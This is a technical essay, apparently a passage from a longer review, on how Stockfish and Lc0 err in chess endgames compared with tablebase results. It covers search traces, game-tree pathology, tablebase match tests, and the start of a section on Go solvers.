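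Either way, the number would not have made the engines equally strong. Joost VandeVondele, who added the setting to Stockfish, calibrated it on games in which each side had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), a version set to 2837 performed at 2792 under those conditions. That rating does not carry over to a depth-1 search. Sadmine and colleagues also do not name the Lc0 network they used or the source of its 2850 rating, and ratings from different pools of opponents cannot be compared directly.

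Two of their conclusions still hold for this test: Stockfish made fewer mistakes with three pieces, and Lc0 made fewer in 11 of the 14 groups of won or drawn four-piece positions. But because the networks had such different tasks and the handicap is uncertain, these results do not establish which network is better at endgames.

### The test with 400 nodes

Sadmine and colleagues then gave both engines up to 400 nodes per move in four groups of positions: drawn KQkr, won KRkp, drawn KRkp and won KRkr. Both made far fewer mistakes than before. Lc0 still made fewer than Stockfish in all four groups, but by a smaller margin. The paper reports these results only in a bar chart, so exact error rates are hard to calculate.

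The follow-up covered four groups, chosen because the engines had differed most clearly there. Lc0 had been ahead in all four, and the follow-up did not include any endings where Stockfish had led, such as KQRkp. It is good evidence that a small search helps both engines, but it cannot show which is better across endgames when both can search.

Giving both engines the same number of nodes also favours Lc0, because Stockfish relies on examining far more positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that, in matches of at least 1,000 games, Stockfish 15.1 needed about 81,000 nodes per move to match Lc0 at 400, roughly 200 times as many. The ratio would depend on the Lc0 network and might differ in endgames, but one would expect Lc0 to lead at 400 nodes each.

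### Mistakes with the last pawn under attack

In eight of the endings, the weaker side has a single pawn against one or two stronger pieces. Sadmine and colleagues checked whether the pawn was under attack in the won positions of these endings. A human player would usually try to capture it and leave the opponent with a bare king.

In KQRkp, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5% of those it got right. Sadmine and colleagues call this a cause for concern. For Lc0, the figures were 51% and 58%.

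These percentages are easier to interpret as error rates. The table below combines them with the published counts:

| Ending | Stockfish, pawn attacked | Stockfish, pawn safe | Lc0, pawn attacked | Lc0, pawn safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRkp | 1.24% | 4.48% | 0.14% | 1.59% |
| KQkp | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.51% | 1.03% |
| KQBkp | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.89% | 1.43% |
| KQNkp | 0.52% | 0.71% | 0.81% | 1.26% |
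| KQRkp | 0.39% | 0.08% | 1.01% | 1.32% |
| KRBkp | 0.54% | 1.18% | 0.60% | 1.78% |
| KRNkp | 0.67% | 1.95% | 0.65% | 2.41% |
| KBNkp | 4.57% | 4.24% | 2.08% | 3.88% |

In all eight endings, Lc0 made mistakes less often when the pawn was under attack, and Stockfish did in six. In KQRkp, however, Stockfish was about five times as likely to make a mistake when the pawn was under attack. Its error rate in those positions, 0.39%, is close to its rate in the other endings with a queen. The ratio is high because Stockfish made so few mistakes in KQRkp when the pawn was not under attack.

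Stalemate could explain this pattern, since it is impossible while Black has a pawn that can move. Suppose White has a king on e3, a queen on g6 and a rook on h1, and Black has a king on a8 and a pawn on b6. White can play the rook to h7 and force mate on the next move, but if the queen takes the pawn, the game is drawn by stalemate.

A depth-1 search by Stockfish could easily miss this stalemate. In the 2022 source code, the main search recognises stalemate, but the quiescence search does not. After the queen takes the pawn, the program would evaluate the position as if play could continue, with White far ahead. Searching one ply deeper would reveal the draw.

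Stalemate would also matter more in KQRkp than in the other endings because White has few other ways to spoil the win. White can lose either the queen or the rook and usually still win with the other. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Counting how many of the roughly 2,080 mistakes were captures that caused stalemate would test it directly.

Sadmine and colleagues conclude that Lc0 makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the last pawn is under attack. Lc0 did make fewer in total across the eight endings, but only because of KRkp and KBNkp. Stockfish made fewer in five of the eight, including KQRkp, where Lc0 made about 5,410.

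### The centipawn-loss comparison

A tablebase shows that a move was a mistake, but not how badly the engine rated it. Sadmine and colleagues measured this with average centipawn loss, the average amount by which a move lowers the evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. They applied it to four-piece positions in which only one of the two engines chose a wrong move. The average was −408 when Lc0 was wrong and 282 when Stockfish was wrong. They conclude from Lc0's larger absolute value that it recognises a weak position better than Stockfish does.

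The numbers do not support that conclusion. Sadmine and colleagues do not say which engine produced the evaluations or how much search it used. If one engine evaluated both sets of moves, a larger loss would mean only that this engine rated Lc0's mistakes as worse. They also do not explain why one average is negative and the other positive. The standard deviations, 1,739 and 1,476, are several times larger than the averages, so a minority of positions with extreme evaluations may account for much of the result.

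Stockfish and Lc0 use different evaluation scales, so the results would not be directly comparable if each engine judged its own moves. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has defined an evaluation of +1 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, instead of tying it to the value of a pawn. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports another mismatch that remains after converting both engines' evaluations to a common scale. Stockfish gives the maximum score when it considers a win likely enough, while Lc0 gives it only for a forced checkmate. The same change in a position can therefore lower the two engines' evaluations by different amounts.

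The two averages also come from different positions. A better test would have both engines evaluate the same positions before and after a wrong move, and would then compare their estimates with the exact results.

### The 2021 rates and newer versions

Comparing these error rates with Haque's from 2021 would be misleading, because Haque filtered out positions where no mistake was possible and Sadmine and colleagues did not.

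Lc0's raw policy also made many more mistakes in KRkr in 2023 (9,150) than in 2021 (252), although the two sets of positions are similar in size. Leaving out the filter cannot add mistakes, so the most likely explanation is that the 2023 network was weaker. The rise does not mean that Lc0 got worse between versions 0.27 and 0.29.

Some of the position sets do not match either. The 2023 test has 569,812 KPkp positions, compared with 4,733,080 in 2021. Without a filter, the later set should be larger. The KQkr set is also smaller in 2023, but the gap is narrower. Sadmine and colleagues mention sampling only for the five-piece endings and do not explain these differences.

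No later study appears to have compared current versions of the two engines against tablebases. Haque and colleagues list the 2023 paper in a 2024 talk but present no newer chess results. Stockfish has changed a great deal since. Version 16 recalibrated the Elo setting, which Stockfish's release notes describe as a way to weaken the engine.

Stockfish 19, from 2026, has a new NNUE architecture. It was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which the developers rescored with a strong Lc0 network, according to Stockfish's announcement. Stockfish's evaluation now depends partly on Lc0's evaluations, so the two engines may share some errors that they did not share in 2023.

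## Individual mistakes traced through the search

Counts of mistakes don't show how Lc0 goes wrong, so Haque picked several positions and recorded how the search's figures for each move changed as the simulations continued. All the traces come from Lc0 0.27 with the strong T60 network and smart pruning off. For some positions, Haque let the search run far beyond the usual 1,600 simulations. There seem to be no similar traces for Stockfish. Sadmine and colleagues counted its mistakes but did not trace any through its search.

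### How the search decides where to look

At each step down the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the formula that current versions of Lc0 use. For a move a, U is:

U(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the positions evaluated so far below move a.
- P(a) is the move's prior, the probability that the policy head gives it.
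- n(a) is the number of visits to move a, and N is the total for all moves in the position.
- c controls how much the search explores, and it grows slowly as visits accumulate.

Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. The value head's estimate for a new position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Its sign flips at each ply back up the tree, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. The search gives checkmates and stalemates their exact values without using the network. A move with no visits has no average yet, so the formula uses a provisional value.

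U drops each time a move is visited and slowly rises while other moves are visited, so the search never permanently stops visiting a move. Lc0 plays the most-visited move, which may not be the one with the highest Q.

### A wrong first guess, quickly corrected

The simplest of Haque's examples is a queen-against-queen ending with Black to move. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, and Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1. Black can check with Qg1 (queen to g1), which wins with mate 5 plies away, or with Qa1, which only draws.

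| Move | Exact result | Prior | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 | Win | 0.0974 | 0.3477 |
| Qa1 | Draw | 0.1065 | 0.0067 |

The raw policy gives the highest probability to Qa1, by less than one percentage point. The value head scores the position after Qg1 much higher, so the search soon settles on Qg1.

A simplified calculation shows how soon. Haque does not report c, but its default in Lc0 0.33 is 1.745. Suppose the search considers only these two moves, has visited each of them once, and finds nothing later that changes their average values. For Qg1, U is then 1.745 × 0.0974 × √2 / 2 = 0.120, and for Qa1 it is 0.131. Adding Q gives 0.468 for Qg1 and 0.138 for Qa1, so the next visit goes to Qg1. The following visits go like this:

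| Visits to Qg1 | Visits to Qa1 | Q + U for Qg1 | Q + U for Qa1 | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.468 | 0.138 | Qg1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.424 | 0.214 | Qg1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.401 | 0.301 | Qg1 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.378 | Qg1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.389 | 0.390 | Qa1 |

Qg1 gets 15 more visits before Qa1 gets its second. In the real position, other moves also took some visits, but the outcome was the same. Haque found that Qg1 had the best evaluation after a few simulations, even though U stayed higher for Qa1 throughout. Errors like this, in which the policy was wrong and the search corrected it, were the most common kind in the test.

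### Positions where the search stays wrong for longer

Search takes much longer to help when the value head also prefers the wrong move. In one KPkr position, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, giving check. Two king moves win, with mate 59 plies away, but both the raw policy and the search choose Kc3, which draws.

| Move | Exact result | Prior | Value |
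|---|---|---|---|
| Kc3 | Draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| Kd3 | Win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| Kd5 | Win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

The value head rates the drawn position after Kc3 as an almost certain win. Its estimate for Kd3 is only slightly lower, but a small difference in value greatly changes the number of visits. If the search compared only Kc3 and Kd3, with c at 1.745 and these values fixed, Kd3 would get about 15% of the first 1,600 visits. The search would spend little time on the positions that could show that Kd3 is better.

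Kc3 kept the highest Q for about 6,000 simulations, while Kd3 gradually caught up. Lc0 did not switch to Kd3 until about 12,000 simulations, because Kd3 also had to overtake Kc3 in visits. The other winning move, Kd5, stayed in third place throughout. Haque says Kd5 had by far the lowest prior and value. But its prior was almost the same as Kd3's, so its low value must have been the main reason it stayed third.

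In other positions, the raw policy picks the right move and the search replaces it with a mistake. One mild case is another queen-against-queen ending, where Kb5 wins in 23 plies and Kd6 draws. The policy rates Kb5 slightly higher (0.0728 against 0.0702), while the value head rates Kd6 slightly higher (0.2834 against 0.2707). With 400 simulations Lc0 plays Kd6, but with 800 it plays Kb5, because the positions further down the winning line get better evaluations.

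A mistake in a KPkp position takes longer to correct. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, with White to move. Moving the pawn to d4 wins, with mate 33 plies away, while Kb3 draws. The policy narrowly prefers d4, with a prior of 0.3563 against 0.348. Haque's text gives Kb3 the higher value, 0.1457 against 0.1053, although the thesis's diagram of the search tree appears to show them reversed.

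Below Kb3, which draws, the search followed perfect play and the values correctly fell towards zero. Below d4, which wins for White, the values were also close to zero at first, so the search was comparing two moves that both looked like draws.

The diagram shows why the search finally preferred d4. Both sides race their pawns and promote to queens. White then gives a series of checks, ending with a queen check from a1. The black king has to leave the first rank, and White can take the queen behind it. The value head gives White more than 0.99 after this last check, but that position is 15 plies from the starting position. The search began to favour d4 at around 1,500 simulations and reached these clearly won positions at 2,200, when Q for d4 rose sharply. From 2,700 simulations on, Lc0 played d4.

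The longest-lasting error was in KQRkq. White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1, against a king on a8 and a queen on f5. White is in check and has five legal moves. Re5 and Kd4 win, with mate 43 plies away, while Kc4, Kc6 and Kd6 draw. Re5 has the highest prior and the highest value, so Lc0 chooses correctly at first. After 36 simulations, however, Lc0 switches to Kd6, which has a higher Q. Another drawing move, Kc6, is the most visited from 3,753 simulations to 80,187. After that, Lc0 settles on the other winning move, Kd4.

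### Why the value head outweighs the policy

These mistakes have a common cause in the formula. As a move collects visits, its U shrinks and its Q comes to dominate the sum. With c at 1.745, a move with a prior of 0.35 that receives half of all visits has a U of about 0.06 after 400 simulations, 0.03 after 1,600 and 0.01 after 10,000. In the KPkp position, the policy's slight preference for d4 would add less than 0.001 at 1,600 simulations if both moves had equal visits, and any consistent difference in value would easily outweigh that.

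Q is an average of the value head's estimates, so it is only as accurate as they are, except where the search reaches the end of the game. If the value head misjudges one position but judges the next few correctly, the average soon improves. If it misjudges most of the positions below a move, more simulations mainly add more wrong estimates. Haque concludes that this is how a search can do worse than no search.

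Averaging also slows the correction. Suppose a winning move has had 1,000 visits with an average value of 0.1, and every later visit returns a value of 1. Raising the average to 0.5 would take another 800 visits. U ensures that a neglected move still gets some visits, but it can take thousands of simulations before enough of them reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly.

Sandmann and colleagues tested the policy's influence more directly in a newer transformer network, T82. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which one of the network's intermediate layers had ranked the right move first but the final policy had not. They then ran Lc0 0.33 on these puzzles with two sets of priors, one from the final layer and one from the layer before it. The value head was the same in both versions. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine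 played the right first move:

| Search budget (nodes) | Final-layer priors | Earlier-layer priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The choice of priors made a large difference in very short searches and almost none at 2,048 nodes. In 97% of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice. In a separate test with the search settings used for training games, the search failed to favour the correct move in only 49 puzzles. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing.

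These results support Haque's explanation, but the success rates would probably be lower for a random set of policy mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network already favored the rest of the solution, giving each later move a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Most puzzles also have too many pieces for a tablebase to check their known solutions.

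### Game-tree pathology

Haque calls the KQRkq case an example of "local pathology", a term from research on game-tree pathology, in which a deeper search leads to worse decisions. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that this can happen, at a time when almost everyone assumed that searching deeper would always help.

Nau studied artificial games without draws. Whenever the choice of move matters in these games, the player has m good moves and n bad ones. A program looks d plies ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and works backward, assuming both sides choose their best moves. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and Nau assumed these errors were independent across positions. For almost all such games, as d increases, the chance of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random choice. This is because the errors make it increasingly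 likely that every move gets the same value, so the program has to choose at random. The result applies only if the search stops before the end of the game.

The effect can already appear in a search of one ply. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, consider a player with two possible moves and a program that misjudges any position 10% of the time. The program could evaluate the current position directly, with a 10% chance of error, or it could evaluate the positions after each move and take the better result. The chance of error in the second method depends on the true results:

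| True result of the two moves | Chance of misjudging the current position |
|---|---|
| Both win | 1% |
| One wins, one loses | 9% |
| Both lose | 19% |

Looking ahead helps in the first two cases but nearly doubles the error in the third, because overrating either losing move is enough to make the position look won. Any game that both sides can win includes positions of this third kind, so Wilson and colleagues expect local pathologies even in games where deeper search usually helps.

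Something similar may have happened in the KQRkq position. After a winning move by White, all of Black's replies lose. If the value head overrates just one of them, the search will visit that reply more often because it looks best for Black, and this will make White's winning move look worse than it is. Haque does not show the search tree for this position, so it is unclear whether this is why Re5 lost its lead.

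Lc0's search also differs from the ones in these studies because it averages values instead of always taking the best one, but pathology can occur with averaging too. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) found it in another family of artificial games, using a version of Monte Carlo tree search without a policy network. They prove that it can occur even when every position is evaluated perfectly, if the search explores widely enough. The exploration constant in their proof must be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for N simulations, or about 17,000 for 1,600 simulations. With a constant that large, the search spreads its visits so evenly that good and bad moves end up with similar averages. Lc0's constant is below 2 in short searches, so the proof does not explain its mistakes, although the two formulas are not directly comparable.

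Another difference is that real evaluation errors are not independent. Wilson and colleagues point out that a program that misjudges one position will often misjudge the positions that follow. Haque's list of KPkp positions in which the policy is right and the search is wrong shows similar clustering. It includes the position described above and another that differs only in having the black pawn on g6 instead of g7. Three other positions on the list have the same pawns and differ only in where the kings stand on the first rank. When errors cluster like this, a search may have to go well beyond the first few moves before its estimates improve.

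Nau noted in 1980 that chess did not appear to be pathological overall. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) later examined which conditions matter most. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is strongest when there are many legal moves, nearby positions often have different results, and the evaluation has only a few possible values. It was not widespread in real games but could occur in some parts of chess. Wilson and colleagues also mention computer scientist Judea Pearl's suggestion that real games avoid the problem because some lines end abruptly, which gives the search a few very accurate values. The KPkp position is a good example, since the search improved once it reached positions in which Black was about to lose the queen.

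Larger search budgets reduced Lc0's total number of mistakes in KQRkq, so this position does not show that more search makes Lc0 worse in general. The first 36 simulations may also have been right only because they relied heavily on the network's raw policy, which happened to be correct. Such cases are rare, but more common with five pieces than with four. Haque lists 27 positions in the KQRkq sample, or about one in 31,000, in which the raw policy is right but the search is wrong at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. In the four-piece endings, the rate is about one in 1.1 million.

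Haque, Wei and Müller write in their conference paper that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endgames they analysed. But Haque reports longer searches for only a few of these positions, so it is unknown how many simulations the others would need. Some positions in Go have remained unsolved even with much more search.

### The longest win

Haque also traced the longest win in KQRkq, a position 131 plies from mate where Lc0 chose a winning move. White has a king on b2, a queen on a8 and a rook on a2. Black has a king on c7 and a queen on d2, giving check. Of White's four legal moves, Kb3 and Kb1 win, Ka3 draws and Ka1 loses. Haque tested this position separately because it was not in the random sample.

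Kb3 had the highest prior and value, and Lc0 chose it from the start. It kept the highest Q and the most visits throughout the search. The search visited the losing move, Ka1, only twice. The second visit, at 1,276 simulations, reached the end of the game, which means Black could have answered Ka1 with immediate checkmate.

Lc0 did not need to see the mate 131 plies away. It only needed to rate a winning move above the two bad ones, and the network's first estimates were good enough for that. The six traced positions show how loosely the distance to mate matches the amount of search required:

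| Ending | Winning move | Plies to mate | When Lc0 chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | Qg1 | 5 | Raw policy only |
| KQkq | Kb5 | 23 | At 400 simulations, but not at 800 |
| KPkp | d4 | 33 | Until about 2,700 simulations |
| KQRkq | Re5 or Kd4 | 43 | From 37 to 80,187 simulations |
| KPkr | Kd3 or Kd5 | 59 | Until about 12,000 simulations |
| KQRkq | Kb3 or Kb1 | 131 | Never |

Haque chose these positions because they were interesting, so they cannot show how often each pattern occurs. In the longest win, Haque checked only the first move, and Lc0 would still have had to avoid mistakes on up to 65 more moves to win.

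## Matches played with and without tablebases

Engine developers can measure how much endgame mistakes affect an engine's results by playing it against a copy of itself. Both copies get the same thinking time, but only one can consult tablebases. If the other often fails to convert wins or hold draws in simple endings, it should score lower over thousands of games. Recent versions of Stockfish score only slightly lower without tablebases.

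### How the matches work

The copy with tables looks up exact results during its search. Once the game itself reaches a position in the tables, the engine searches only the moves that keep the win or draw, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. From then on it cannot make a mistake, so it keeps any half-point it has gained from the other copy's errors.

Developers convert the match score into Elo. If one copy takes a share s of the points, its lead is:

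lead = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Near an even score, one Elo point changes the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, so detecting small differences takes many games. Peterson (2018), in *The Effect of Endgame Tablebases on Modern Chess Engines*, an undergraduate project, tested three engines with and without five-piece tables over 250 games each, at 10 seconds per side. The tables seemed to add 22 Elo to a weak engine, 24 to a medium one and 10 to Stockfish 9. But Stockfish's result, 31 wins, 21 losses and 198 draws, has a margin of error of about 20 Elo, twice the measured gain. Peterson also concluded that tables help stronger engines more in longer games, but from only 100 games per engine.

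### Stockfish's shrinking gain

The Stockfish project ran much larger matches with six-piece tables for ten versions of its engine. Each side had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. Uski (2025) posted the project's result for version 17.1 on the TalkChess forum that October, in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*.

| Stockfish version | Gain from tables (Elo) | Games per net point |
|---|---|---|
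| 6 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 24 |
| 7 | 15.6 ± 1.3 | 22 |
| 8 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 22 |
| 9 | 16.5 ± 1.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 16.2 ± 1.5 | 21 |
| 11 | 15.8 ± 1.5 | 22 |
| 12 | 7.2 ± 1.4 | 48 |
| 13 | 11.1 ± 1.4 | 31 |
| 14 | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 48 |
| 15 | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 129 |
| 17.1 | 1.3 ± 1.5 | 275 |

The last column converts each gain into points. In the 50,000 games with version 17.1, the copy with tablebases scored 25,091 points and the copy without them scored 24,909. This lead of 182 points is equivalent to turning one draw into a win about every 275 games. For version 9, the lead was equivalent to doing so about every 21 games.

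The margin for version 17.1 runs from slightly below zero to 2.7 Elo, so a small gain is likely but not certain. It also overlaps with the margin for version 15. The two tests used different hardware, with the earlier series keeping the tables in memory and the test of 17.1 reading them from a fast solid-state drive.

The gain from tablebases fell most in version 12, the first to use NNUE. Better endgame evaluation is the obvious explanation, though the gain rose again in version 13 by more than the margins of error would suggest. Slower lookups are an unlikely cause. In the thread that Uski started, de Man suspects the time penalty has become very small, partly because NNUE takes longer than the old method to evaluate a position, so a lookup adds relatively less time.

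The copy without tablebases may also have learned from them indirectly. In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), another TalkChess thread, Guy Russo says that the training data for engines' neural networks included tablebase results. If that is true of Stockfish, the match compares an engine that can look up exact results with one that learned from some of them in training.

The 2026 announcements of Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 report gains of up to 46 and 44 Elo, respectively, over the previous version, but neither reports a match played with and without tablebases. Stockfish 18 is also better at detecting stalemates and evaluating fortresses, positions where the weaker side draws by keeping the enemy pieces out. Both changes could make tablebases even less useful.

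### The effect of piece count, time and openings

An older test compared tables of different sizes. Four copies of a development version of Stockfish 10 played a tournament of about 82,600 games per copy, again at 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move:

| Tables available | Rating within the tournament |
|---|---|
| None | −7 ± 2 |
| Up to 4 pieces | −7 ± 2 |
| Up to 5 pieces | 2 ± 2 |
| Up to 6 pieces | 13 ± 2 |

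Tablebases with up to four pieces made no measurable difference to Stockfish's match results. Either Stockfish rarely made mistakes in those endings when it had time to search, or it rarely reached them with the result still in doubt. Four-piece endings supplied most of the positions in the error counts of 2021 and 2023, so even a complete list of mistakes in those endings may have little bearing on an engine's results.

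When engines had six times as much time, using six-piece tables added 10.6 ± 2.3 Elo over 25,892 games, roughly half the 20-point gap in the tournament. More thinking time seems to replace part of the tables' benefit.

A test from September 2025 used the same longer time limit, 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski reports a gain of 1.8 ± 1.5 Elo over 38,184 games, or one net point in about 196 games. Uski says the test used seven-piece tables, but another poster, Kolby Mcgowan, replied that the tables had only six pieces. Uski also says they took 8.5 TB of memory. If that is right, they must have had seven pieces, because the whole six-piece set takes only 160 GB. Even then, the gain would be too close to version 17.1's result with six-piece tables to show that the extra piece helped.

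All the matches in the table of versions began from positions in which White had a large advantage. Engines of this strength draw most games from balanced positions, but a lopsided start leaves many games on the border between a win and a draw, where one error can change the result. Even so, 45% of the games with version 17.1 were draws.

Matches from more balanced openings show no measurable gain from tablebases. In a 4,000-game match reported in *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?* (Infuehr, 2021), the result for the copy with tables was −1.3 ± 3.7 Elo, and 88% of the games were draws. *7 piece tablebase "benefit"* (2021) compared four copies of Stockfish, one without tables and the others with five-, six- and seven-piece tables. Each played 1,500 games and scored between 745.5 and 754 points, a spread that chance could easily produce.

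The 4,000-game match also had a draw rule that would hide endgame mistakes. From move 34 on, the match software declared a draw once the evaluations had stayed within a fifth of a pawn of zero for eight moves, so an engine could not go on to lose a drawn ending after that. The Stockfish project's series for versions 6 to 15 had no such rule.

### What the score leaves out

The Elo gain from tablebases is the net effect of the mistakes they prevent, the better choices they allow earlier in the game, and the time that lookups take. A gain near zero could mean that the engine makes few endgame mistakes, or that the time lost on lookups cancels the benefit of preventing them.

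The design also misses many errors that either copy makes before the tables apply, while more than six pieces are on the board. If one copy spoils a winning position and the other gives the win back two moves later, the final score reflects neither mistake. Errors that both copies make equally often also cancel out over a long match.

Many games never reach an ending with few pieces while the result is still in doubt. In Infuehr's thread, the poster yurikvelo argues that in fast games the decisive errors come before tablebases have any effect. *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020) covers 1,300 games. The organisers ended 326 of them (25%) by looking up the result in a tablebase, and stopped another 784 earlier under rules based mainly on the engines' own evaluations.

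An equal score also doesn't show that the engine evaluates endgames correctly. Christopher Whittington claimed in the 2021 thread that Stockfish's own knowledge must be as powerful as a six-piece tablebase, since tables no longer added Elo. A poster called Sesse disagreed, citing drawn endings in which one side is a pawn or two ahead. Stockfish without tables often wrongly shows a clear advantage there, but its opponent still holds the draw. Tables would correct the evaluation without changing the result.

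Sesse's objection is sound, because an engine only needs to rank a good move first, which it can do even with inaccurate values for every move. These matches measure only the benefit of tables with a few pieces, so it is a separate question how far a small loss in play supports conclusions about positions with more pieces.

### Endgame errors in tournament games

Reports on the TCEC describe individual endgame errors by engines that had far more time than in these matches. In the Season 14 final, in 2019, each side had two hours plus 15 seconds per move. *TCEC14* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) describes how Lc0 missed a win against Stockfish in game 65. Lc0 had a knight and two pawns against a bishop and a pawn, seven pieces in all, counting the kings.

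The win required a capture 26 moves away. Lc0 got within 11 plies of it, but by then only 9 plies remained before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw. Each of its earlier moves may have kept a theoretical win while making too little progress toward the capture. Lc0 lost half a point through this failure, which tests of single moves do not detect.

AllieStein, another neural-network engine, had the same trouble in Season 20. It had a winning position with a queen and pawn against a rook and two pawns, again with seven pieces on the board, but did not find the plan in time. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* suggests that the engine would probably have won if the rule had allowed 100 moves.

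The fifty-move rule can also make a mistake harmless. In Season 14, the engine Nirvana played a bishop move that, according to the tables, loses by force, but it claimed a draw with the same move. In Season 20, Arasan made a losing king move just before the count ran out, and that game was also a draw. A tablebase that ignores the count would mark both moves as mistakes, although neither changed the result.

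Several other errors came from engines without tables:

- In Season 17, Haworth and Hernandez report, Winter gave up a draw with a king move and lost to Defenchess.
- Seer lost a game in Season 20 after a wrong knight capture.
- A0lite missed a seven-piece win with a rook move in the same season.

A spectating engine with seven-piece tablebases showed that A0lite also gave away a winning position twice in one game. The opponent must have made a losing mistake in between, so the game contained at least three mistakes. The game was drawn, and the tournament table records only half a point for each side.

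These cases show that engines made endgame mistakes in serious games, including engines that had six-piece tables when seven pieces were left. They do not give an error rate, because the reports cover notable moments and do not count the positions the engines played correctly. Most of the engines without tables were also much weaker than Stockfish and Lc0.

### Positions that arise in real games

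Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016) took their positions from human games, whereas Haque used complete sets. They searched about 200 million online amateur games and 1 million tournament games by top players for positions with six or fewer pieces, and used a tablebase to label the move played in each.

After excluding lost positions, the researchers had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They defined a mistake as the engine studies did and also excluded positions in which no mistake was possible. But they counted each position every time it arose, and some arose thousands of times.

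The difficulty of the position mattered more than the skill of the player. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are mistakes, β. This is also the chance that a random move would be a mistake. They found that the observed error rate roughly followed the formula:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely the player is to choose any given good move than any given bad one. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players, which gives these approximate error rates:

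| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made mistakes more often when β was 0.9 than players rated 1200 did when it was 0.3. In a sample of amateur moves, half of them mistakes, the researchers could predict whether a move was a mistake with 73% accuracy from β alone, 55% from the two players' ratings, and 53% from the time left on the clock, compared with 50% from guessing.

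The same player's error rate can therefore vary greatly with the mix of positions. If half the positions in a test have a β of 0.1 and half have a β of 0.9, the formula gives top players an error rate of about 4.2%. If only a tenth of the positions are of the harder kind, the rate falls to 0.9%.

The same must be true of engines to some degree, though β may not be the right measure of difficulty for a program that searches. The complete sets include easy positions that games rarely reach, but strong play may also lead to familiar endings that the engine handles well. Without a count of how often engines reach each position, it is impossible to say whether they err more often in games or on the complete sets. Labelling the moves in a large collection of engine games, as Anderson and colleagues did for human games, would answer this.

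### When exact values lead to worse play

Access to exact results does not always help an engine. In 2018, Lc0 0.17 could read the WDL tables but not the DTZ tables, so it could look up a position only immediately after a capture or pawn move and otherwise had to rely on its own search. LCZero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* reports that this limited access made the engine stronger on average but sometimes led it to throw away games.

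Suppose Lc0 had seven pieces on the board and estimated its chance of winning at 99%. If it could give up a piece to reach a six-piece position that the tables listed as won, the search valued that position at 100%, so Lc0 gave up the piece. It then had to win the new ending without help, and some of these endings were very hard. According to LCZero, Lc0 quite often drew or lost games that it would have won or drawn without tables.

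Giving up the piece was not a mistake by the tablebase definition, because the position was a win before and after. The value of 100% was also correct, but only for a player able to follow it with perfect moves. Lc0's estimate of 99% reflected its chances in actual play, and the search compared the two numbers as if they meant the same thing. DTZ tables solve this problem by showing the engine how to make progress.

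Drawn positions raise a similar problem that DTZ does not solve. Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, points out that a tablebase gives all drawing moves the same value, although some make the draw hard for the opponent and others make it easy. De Man explains in the same thread that when Stockfish reaches a drawn position in the tables, it rules out the losing moves and then searches the rest without further lookups. This should let it look for moves that might cause trouble, but Stockfish now correctly evaluates so many of these endings as draws that its search often cannot tell the difficult moves from the harmless ones either.

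## Tests against exact solvers in Go, Connect Four and other games

The tests so far all use chess, and their results could be peculiar to that game. Researchers also have exact answers for certain Go positions and for every position in several smaller games. Programs with the same design as Lc0 also fall short of perfect play in these games, but longer searches corrected far fewer of the errors in Go than in chess.

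### How a solver splits up a Go endgame

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more territory. Nobody can build a Go tablebase like the ones for chess. Captures leave only a few pieces in a chess endgame, but a Go board fills up as the game goes on, so the number of possible positions never becomes small enough to list.

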